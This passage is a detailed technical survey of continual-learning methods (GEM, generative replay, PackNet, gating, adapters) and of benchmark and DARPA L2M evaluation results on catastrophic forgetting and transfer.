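In the two-weight model of forgetting, task A needs $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and task B needs $w_1 = 3$. Plain gradient descent lost task A by raising $w_1$ alone. Under GEM, the two tasks' gradients conflict as soon as the sum of the weights exceeds 2. The closest permitted step then raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount, which keeps the sum constant. With small steps, training ends very near $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, the weights that solve both tasks.

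Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks of digits rotated by different angles, with a single pass through the data. GEM reached an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 55% for EWC and 53% for plain training. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points during later training, a rare case of positive backward transfer. This is possible because GEM's constraint forbids increases in the old losses but allows decreases.

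GEM's main drawback is the computation needed to find a gradient for every earlier task at every step. A-GEM, a variant that needs less computation, uses one average gradient for all of them. In a CIFAR-100 test that identified the task, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) calls GEM's performance disappointing and suggests that GEM underuses its stored examples. GEM uses them to block updates that would increase the loss on them, but unlike ordinary replay, it doesn't train on them to lower that loss. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's concern that a network would memorize the stored examples is reasonable, but iCaRL's results show that training on a small stored set can work well.

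### Doing without the old data

Sometimes the old data are unavailable because nobody kept them or they belong to someone else. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used only images from the new task. Before training, they ran these images through the old network and recorded its outputs. They then added output units for the new task and trained those units alone. Finally, they trained the whole network to give the right answers on the new task while reproducing the recorded outputs for the old one.

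On split MNIST, for example, the old network has learned 0 and 1, and the new images show 2s and 3s. The old network still scores each 2 as a possible 0 or 1. Neither label is correct, but preserving those scores helps preserve the function that tells 0s from 1s.

The method worked well on photographs, where Li and Hoiem got results similar to those of joint training. It fails when the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, because the network's responses to the new inputs are then a poor guide to how it handles the old ones. Van de Ven and Tolias tested it on ten permuted MNIST tasks, each of which scrambles the images in a different way. It averaged 69.8% even when they told the network which task it faced, well below the 81.8% of training with no protection against forgetting.

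Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, instead trained a second network to imitate the old inputs. Their system has a generator, which produces images, and a solver, which classifies them. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces artificial images and the old solver labels them. The new solver trains on these and the real data from the new task. The new generator trains on the same images so that it doesn't forget how to produce the old ones.

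Errors could build up as each generator learns from the output of the last. To test this, Shin and colleagues trained a solver on real digits and then trained four more in succession, each on its predecessor's output. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the fifth. They also trained a system on handwritten digits and then on photographs of house numbers. Replaying generated images preserved its ability to recognize handwritten digits as well as replaying real ones did. In a test on permuted digits, replaying random noise labeled by the old solver did not help, so the replayed images must somewhat resemble the originals.

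### How much replay is enough?

The objections to replay concern storage, privacy and computation. Storage may be the least serious for small images. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that many thousands of compressed images take up about as much memory as the network itself. Privacy is a harder problem, because a hospital, for example, may have no right to keep old records. Generative replay allows the originals to be deleted, but the generator can memorize individual examples, so deletion alone doesn't guarantee privacy. Schwarz and colleagues also objected that generative replay merely shifts the forgetting problem to the generator.

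One objection to replay is that rehearsing every old task whenever a new one arrives is computationally little better than retraining from scratch. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020), van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias tested how much rehearsal a network needs. Siegelmann had launched L2M at DARPA.

On split MNIST, they cut replay to one generated image for every 128 new ones. In the class-incremental condition, this still beat every method they tested that did not use replay. They also shrank the generator's hidden layers to ten units each. This made its digits visibly poor, but accuracy fell only moderately.

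Their explanation is that keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. To test this, they reset the network's weights before each new task, so it had to relearn the old tasks from the replayed images. A few images, or poor ones, were then no longer enough.

But Split MNIST is an easy test, and plain generative replay broke down on harder ones. On a sequence of 100 permuted MNIST tasks, it did better than synaptic intelligence for the first ten, then declined rapidly after about 15. On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes, it did worse than plain training even when the experimenters told the network which task it was doing. The images it generated were too poor to be useful.

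Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias responded with several changes inspired by the brain. They merged the generator into the main network and enabled it to produce examples of a chosen class. For each class or task, they switched off a different random set of units in the generating part of the network. They also replaced single-answer labels with probabilities. Their most influential change was to replay hidden representations instead of pixels, as they reasoned that the brain doesn't send its memories all the way back to the retina.

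For hidden replay, they first trained the early layers on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with different classes, then froze them. These layers turn an image of 3,072 numbers into 1,024 features. The generator only has to produce plausible features, which feed directly into the later layers. The early layers must stay fixed, or the replayed features would stop matching those of real images, so the network may have trouble with images very unlike the CIFAR-10 photographs.

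With all the changes, generative replay overtook synaptic intelligence on the 100 permutations, and the two combined reached 90.4% accuracy. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, the combination ended at 34.4%, compared with 1% for guessing. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias knew of no method that did better without storing data, but the result was substantially below joint training and far from good enough for most practical uses.

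In a 2019 presentation, Praveen Pilly, from another L2M team at HRL Laboratories, described a network that learned to predict the next frame in six Atari games, one game after another. Its loss on old games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it. HRL proposed that a self-driving car could do its replay while parked. These figures measure only how well the network predicts images, and a system could predict a game well without being able to play it.

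### Giving each task its own part of the network

Architectural methods reduce interference by using different units or weights for different tasks. Training a separate network for each task would eliminate interference, but then learning one task could not help with another.

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, let new tasks use features learned on earlier ones. The programmer trains an ordinary network, called a column, on the first task. For each later task, the programmer freezes the existing columns and adds a new one, whose layers receive input from the earlier columns as well as from their own. Because the old columns stay frozen, the network can't forget earlier tasks, but it also can't get better at them.

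Adding columns makes the network larger. If every column connects to all the earlier ones, ten columns need 45 sets of connections between columns and 20 columns need 190. Li and Hoiem write that such methods can also do worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the new task has little data, because the new parts must learn many weights from scratch.

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced in 2017, fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After training on the first task, it removes the weights closest to zero, which usually contribute least, and briefly retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy. It then freezes the remaining weights and trains the removed ones on the next task, which can use the frozen weights but not change them. A stored mask records which weights each task uses.

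PackNet's network has a fixed size, so it runs out of free weights as tasks are added. If each task takes half of the free weights, about 3% of the network's weights remain free after five tasks. The program also needs the task's identity to apply the right mask.

Context-dependent gating is simpler. In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) switched off a random 80% of the hidden units for each task and always used the same selection for that task. This adds almost no computation. A weight between two hidden layers is used only if the units at both ends are active, so each task uses about 4% of these weights (0.2 × 0.2), and any two tasks share very few.

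Over a long sequence, however, later tasks become more likely to reuse a given weight from the first task. The chance that at least one of the next nine tasks will do so is $1 - 0.96^9$, or about 31%. Over the next 99 tasks, it is about 98%. This is consistent with Masse and colleagues' results on permuted MNIST, where gating alone averaged 97.1% accuracy after ten tasks but only 61.4% after 100.

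| Method | Accuracy after 100 permutations | Task named in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 19.1% | No |
| Gating alone | 61.4% | Yes |
| Synaptic intelligence alone | 82.3% | No |
| Synaptic intelligence with a task signal | 89.6% | Yes |
| Synaptic intelligence with gating | 95.4% | Yes |

Gating and weight protection work well together because synaptic intelligence protects the weights that tasks share, while gating leaves more weights unimportant to old tasks and so free to change. The combination's advantage over synaptic intelligence alone grew with the length of the sequence. After 500 permutations, the combination still averaged 90.7% accuracy, while synaptic intelligence alone had fallen to 54.9%.

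The comparison overstates the benefit of gating, however, because the combined system is given the identity of each permutation and synaptic intelligence alone is not. When Masse and colleagues gave the network an extra input identifying the task, without any gating, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.6%, more than half of the total gain. Brain-inspired replay with synaptic intelligence reached its 90.4% without this information.

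Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that having a system identify the task for itself is also a class-incremental problem, since the system was not trained on the tasks together.

### Replay, adapters and memory in large models

Developers of large language models use replay when they continue pretraining on new text. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested this on a model with 10 billion weights. They raised the learning rate again when the new training began, gradually lowered it, and drew 5% of the training text from the old data. The model performed about as well as one trained from scratch on both datasets, with much less compute. Both datasets were mostly English, and a larger shift, such as from English to German, required more replay.

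Low-rank adapters resemble progressive networks on a small scale. The developer freezes a table of weights $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables, and the model then uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536. A developer can keep one adapter per task and switch between them if something identifies the task. Training the same adapter on one task after another can still cause forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) reported that low-rank adapters learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less.

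A sparse memory layer contains many memory slots, and each piece of text activates only a few of them. The input determines which weights are used, so no task label is needed. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, updated only the slots that new facts activated much more than ordinary pretraining text did. On questions the model could previously answer, its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with low-rank adapters, and 11% with sparse memory, although all three methods learned the new facts equally well. In 1991, French blamed forgetting on overlap between representations, and such overlap still seems to matter in models of this kind.

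Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge between parts of the model that change often as text comes in and parts that change rarely and keep information for longer. Google reported that its test model, Hope, predicted text better than similarly sized standard transformers, the usual architecture for language models.

Many deployed systems avoid catastrophic forgetting by keeping new information outside the weights. The software saves documents or notes, searches them when a user asks something, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The weights don't change, so nothing in the network is overwritten, and an operator can correct or delete a note at any time. But the system has to find the right note each time, and the model doesn't get better at using what the note contains.

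## What the benchmarks and DARPA's own tests showed

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), which received L2M funding, compared the main methods on the same network under all three test conditions. The table shows some of its split MNIST results, averaged over all five pairs of digits at the end of training.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
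|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

A score of 20% in the last column means the network recognizes only 8s and 9s, which make up about a fifth of the test images. Even with EWC, the network learns to answer 8 or 9 for any image, because those are the only correct answers during the final task.

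The 59% for plain training in the domain-incremental condition is almost as bad. With only two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so a network that classified the last pair perfectly and did no better than chance on the other four would score (100 + 4 × 50)/5 = 60%.

Other researchers had reported poor results for EWC even in the task-incremental condition. Van de Ven and Tolias got a good result there only with a penalty several orders of magnitude stronger than usual. They needed such a strong penalty because telling two digits apart is so easy that the Fisher information is almost zero by the end of each task.

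Results also depend on the choice of sequence. In the domain-incremental condition on permuted MNIST, EWC reached 94.3% and generative replay 95.1%. On that test alone, the two methods would look about equally good.

Digits are easy to generate, which favors generative replay. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), the journal version of the study, added CIFAR-100, again in ten tasks. In the class-incremental condition, generative replay reached 9.7% accuracy, against 7.7% for plain training and 49.8% for joint training. Replaying stored photographs reached 37.6% but required keeping a fifth of the training set. A-GEM, which uses the same photographs only to constrain each training step, reached 20.4% and needed more computation.

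The best result, 46.8%, came from a system that learns a separate generative model for each class and assigns an image to the class whose model fits it best. Van de Ven and colleagues think weight protection fails here because it offers no such way to compare classes from different tasks.

### Did the benchmarks flatter the methods?

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the popular tests hid the weaknesses of weight protection. They proposed five requirements for a fair test:

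- Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes makes confident mistakes.
- All tasks share the same outputs.
- The network does not learn during testing which task it faces.
- It cannot go back and train freely on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

Permuted MNIST fails the first requirement. Farquhar and Gal compared it to a Mars rover that finds all its sensors randomly rewired whenever it reaches new terrain. In reality, new situations tend to look confusingly like old ones. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) measures the difference using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a network is completely confident. The average entropy of predictions on the second task was 0.45 for permuted MNIST and 0.003 for split MNIST. In split MNIST, a network trained only on 0s and 1s classifies a 2 as one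 of them with near certainty. Its error on the new task is therefore large, and French had found that large errors combined with overlap cause the worst forgetting.

Class-incremental split MNIST is the simplest test that meets all five requirements. When Farquhar and Gal ran EWC and a related method on it, both forgot every pair except the last. When they kept the training the same but ruled out digits from other pairs during testing, every method succeeded. So the networks could still tell a 1 from a 0, but not from a 7. Only Farquhar and Gal's own version of generative replay did nearly perfectly without this help. They had an interest in that result, but van de Ven and Tolias found the same pattern.

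*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), also funded by L2M, compared the published methods with simple alternatives. On task-incremental split MNIST, the unprotected network scored 93.5% when trained with Adam, the optimizer researchers usually used for it, and 98.1% with Adagrad, which takes smaller and smaller steps on weights that have already received large gradients. EWC scored 97.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of weight protection in this test therefore came from a poor choice of baseline.

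Hsu and colleagues also gave ordinary replay the same amount of extra memory that online EWC uses, enough for about 4,400 compressed digits. Replay then reached 95.6% in the class-incremental condition, ahead of generative replay (91.2%) and GEM (92.2%).

In 2020, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania's *GDumb* introduced a method that does not learn continually. GDumb stores examples as they arrive, up to a fixed limit. When the store is full and a new class appears, it makes room by deleting random examples from the largest class. To make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone. Prabhu and colleagues tested GDumb in ten experimental setups, most taken from papers that had introduced other methods, and reported that it was the most accurate method in almost all of them.

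Prabhu and colleagues report in their supplement that a version of GDumb with a better network reached 97.4% accuracy on class-incremental MNIST with only 250 stored digits. A similar version reached only 27.6% on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored photographs. GDumb's success on MNIST is therefore partly due to how little data is needed to learn digits.

Not everyone accepted the comparison. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) calls GDumb surprisingly effective but not a valid continual-learning strategy, because it has to retrain from scratch for each new task. *FETCH* (2024) adds that licensing and privacy can rule out storing raw data. These are good reasons not to use GDumb in practice, but they do not explain why a method that has the same stored examples and a network that has already learned from earlier data should do worse than a network trained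 from scratch.

To answer the criticism that the task-incremental condition is too easy, van de Ven and colleagues compared continual-learning methods with a separate network for each task, a test they recommend. They divided one network's weights among ten small networks, which averaged 76.8% on CIFAR-100. EWC, synaptic intelligence and ordinary replay all scored slightly lower. These methods had largely prevented forgetting but gained nothing from learning the tasks in a shared network.

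### Five systems, five measures

DARPA's own tests used more varied tasks, most of which required a system to act in a simulated world. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, describe the systems of five teams:

- The University of Pennsylvania worked on a household robot that recognizes and finds objects, in the simulator AI Habitat.
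- Teledyne worked on a drone that classifies emergency vehicles and traffic equipment, in AirSim.
- HRL Laboratories worked on an agent that drives cars and motorcycles, in CARLA.
- Argonne National Laboratory worked on an agent that explores, avoids hazards and collects objects, in L2Explorer.
- SRI International worked on an agent that plays small combat and collection games in StarCraft II.

Each run alternated between training on one task and testing on all of them, with no learning during the tests. In the condensed version, each task appeared once, for long enough to master it. In the dispersed version, the training on each task came in three shorter blocks, with other tasks in between. The evaluators then calculated five measures:

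| Measure | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later score on a task minus the score just after training on it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an untrained task after learning another, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task after learning another, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score during training, divided by that of a single-task expert | 1 |
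| Sample efficiency | Peak score relative to the expert's, multiplied by how many times faster the system reached its peak | 1 |

Suppose a robot scores 80 at finding chairs after training on that task, and 72 after it has learned to find sinks. Its performance maintenance is −8 and its backward transfer is 0.9. If it matches the expert's peak after half as much training as the expert needed, its sample efficiency is 2.

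The results cover 18 configurations, including earlier versions of some systems and versions with a component changed or removed. Forward transfer passed its threshold in 13 of them and performance maintenance in only 3. The total number of passes is uncertain, because the text gives 52 out of 90 and a table caption gives 45 out of 85. The table's p-values can't resolve the discrepancy, because a low p-value doesn't necessarily indicate a pass. One Pennsylvania agent has a p-value of 0.006 for maintenance even though its average was far below zero.

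Forward transfer was also easier to achieve than the count suggests. If an untrained agent scores almost nothing, a small improvement can multiply its score, so HRL's average of about 10 does not mean that its agent had become a good driver. SRI expected high forward transfer even from a system not designed for lifelong learning, because four of SRI's six game variants involved combat. Conversely, a system could fail on maintenance with very little forgetting, as HRL's did in the condensed version with an average of −0.24.

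### Two agents in development

The Pennsylvania team's robot had to find objects such as chairs and sinks in simulated homes. Its first version generated extra rewards for itself, which the team expected to help with transfer, but it forgot badly, with a maintenance score of −60. The team replaced it with a factorized model, which builds the solution to each task from shared components, and the score rose to −14. After further changes aimed at maintenance, the score reached 4.

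The final score varied so much between runs that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The robot had probably stopped forgetting, but there is no good evidence that it was improving on old tasks. Its relative performance rose from 0.75 to 0.88, still below an expert trained on one task. The team suspected that the realistic homes made learning harder.

Sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83 between the second version and the third. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between learning quickly and learning robustly. The evidence is weak, since the earlier figure had a standard deviation of 1.96. Across all the systems, the correlation between maintenance and sample efficiency was only −0.25.

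HRL's agent learned to drive a car, a motorcycle, and a motorcycle in the opposite lane, each in clear and rainy weather. It combined 11 components, including a method for protecting weights that had an adjustable stiffness similar to EWC's. The team cut the stiffness to a tenth in the dispersed version of the test and compared 15 matched pairs of runs.

| Measure | Normal stiffness | One-tenth stiffness |
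|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −2.73 | 0.26 |
| Forward transfer | 9.96 | 9.52 |
| Backward transfer | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Relative performance | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| Sample efficiency | 7.07 | 3.23 |

Weaker protection seems to have reduced forgetting, although a simple trade-off between stability and plasticity would imply the opposite. HRL had predicted this. In the dispersed version, a training block can end before the agent has learned to drive well. Strong protection then preserves its bad driving and hinders learning when the task returns. The gain in maintenance was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), but the gain in relative performance and the loss of sample efficiency were.

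In the condensed version, the average maintenance score of SRI's StarCraft agent rose from −5.68 to −0.53 when it replayed after each task change it detected instead of on a fixed schedule, although the results varied widely between runs.

### Systems that never recovered

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds require perfection, since any forgetting or any shortfall against an expert counts as a failure. Their evaluation did not include how much computing the systems needed. By a rough estimate, early versions of the systems took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long per unit of experience as the same algorithms did when learning a single task.

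Another planned measure, performance recovery, would have tested whether a system that lost a skill regained it faster as it gained experience. It was abandoned partly because the scores were too noisy and partly because some systems never returned to their earlier level. Baker and colleagues connect the failure to recover to primacy bias, a finding from reinforcement learning that an agent's early experience limits how well it eventually performs.

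A network can also gradually get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two classes of photographs apart. After thousands of tasks, standard networks did little better on a new pair than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Resetting a small fraction of rarely used units throughout training largely prevented the decline.

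This differs from forgetting because the networks did badly on the task they were currently learning. A method could therefore preserve every old skill and still eventually fail to learn new ones. L2M's driving runs had only six task variants, too few to show whether the agent would keep learning through hundreds more.

### What became of the safety limits

When DARPA launched L2M, it asked for limits that a learning system could not override, and it still included safety limits in the program's main objective in 2019. None of the five measures tests these limits. HRL's driving agent lost points for collisions, and a collision ended the attempt, but a penalty discourages an action without ruling it out.

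HRL worked on safety. Its slides in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021) list two components for adapting safely to new tasks and a measure called Learn Burn, but their results table gives only the five standard measures, not Learn Burn. The abstract of HRL's final report, which the Air Force Research Laboratory (2022) published, also names safe adaptation as a goal.

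In 2021, Djordje Grbic and Sebastian Risi separately tested the idea behind one of these components. They first trained an "instinct" network in a setting where mistakes did no harm. The network then monitored an agent learning a new task and could override the agent's actions near a hazard. In simulation, this agent performed about as well as an ordinary one and broke safety rules much less often during training. This is the closest L2M work came to the limits DARPA had asked for, but the instinct network is itself trained and can fail to recognize a hazard.

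### Testing language models and agents

A large language model has no short list of earlier tasks to retest, so researchers can't check everything it used to know. In the fine-tuning studies of 2025 and 2026, researchers such as Shenfeld and Marek instead taught a model something new, then measured how well it had learned and how much it had lost on unrelated material. L2M's evaluators also compared new learning with forgetting, but they had a short list of earlier tasks to retest.

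For agents that store their experience as text outside the weights, the main question is whether old experience helps with new tasks. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), by Junhao Zheng and colleagues, tested language-model agents on sequences of related tasks involving databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). A form of replay that added records of earlier tasks to the model's input helped only to a limited extent, because some records were irrelevant and the model could take in only so much text at once.
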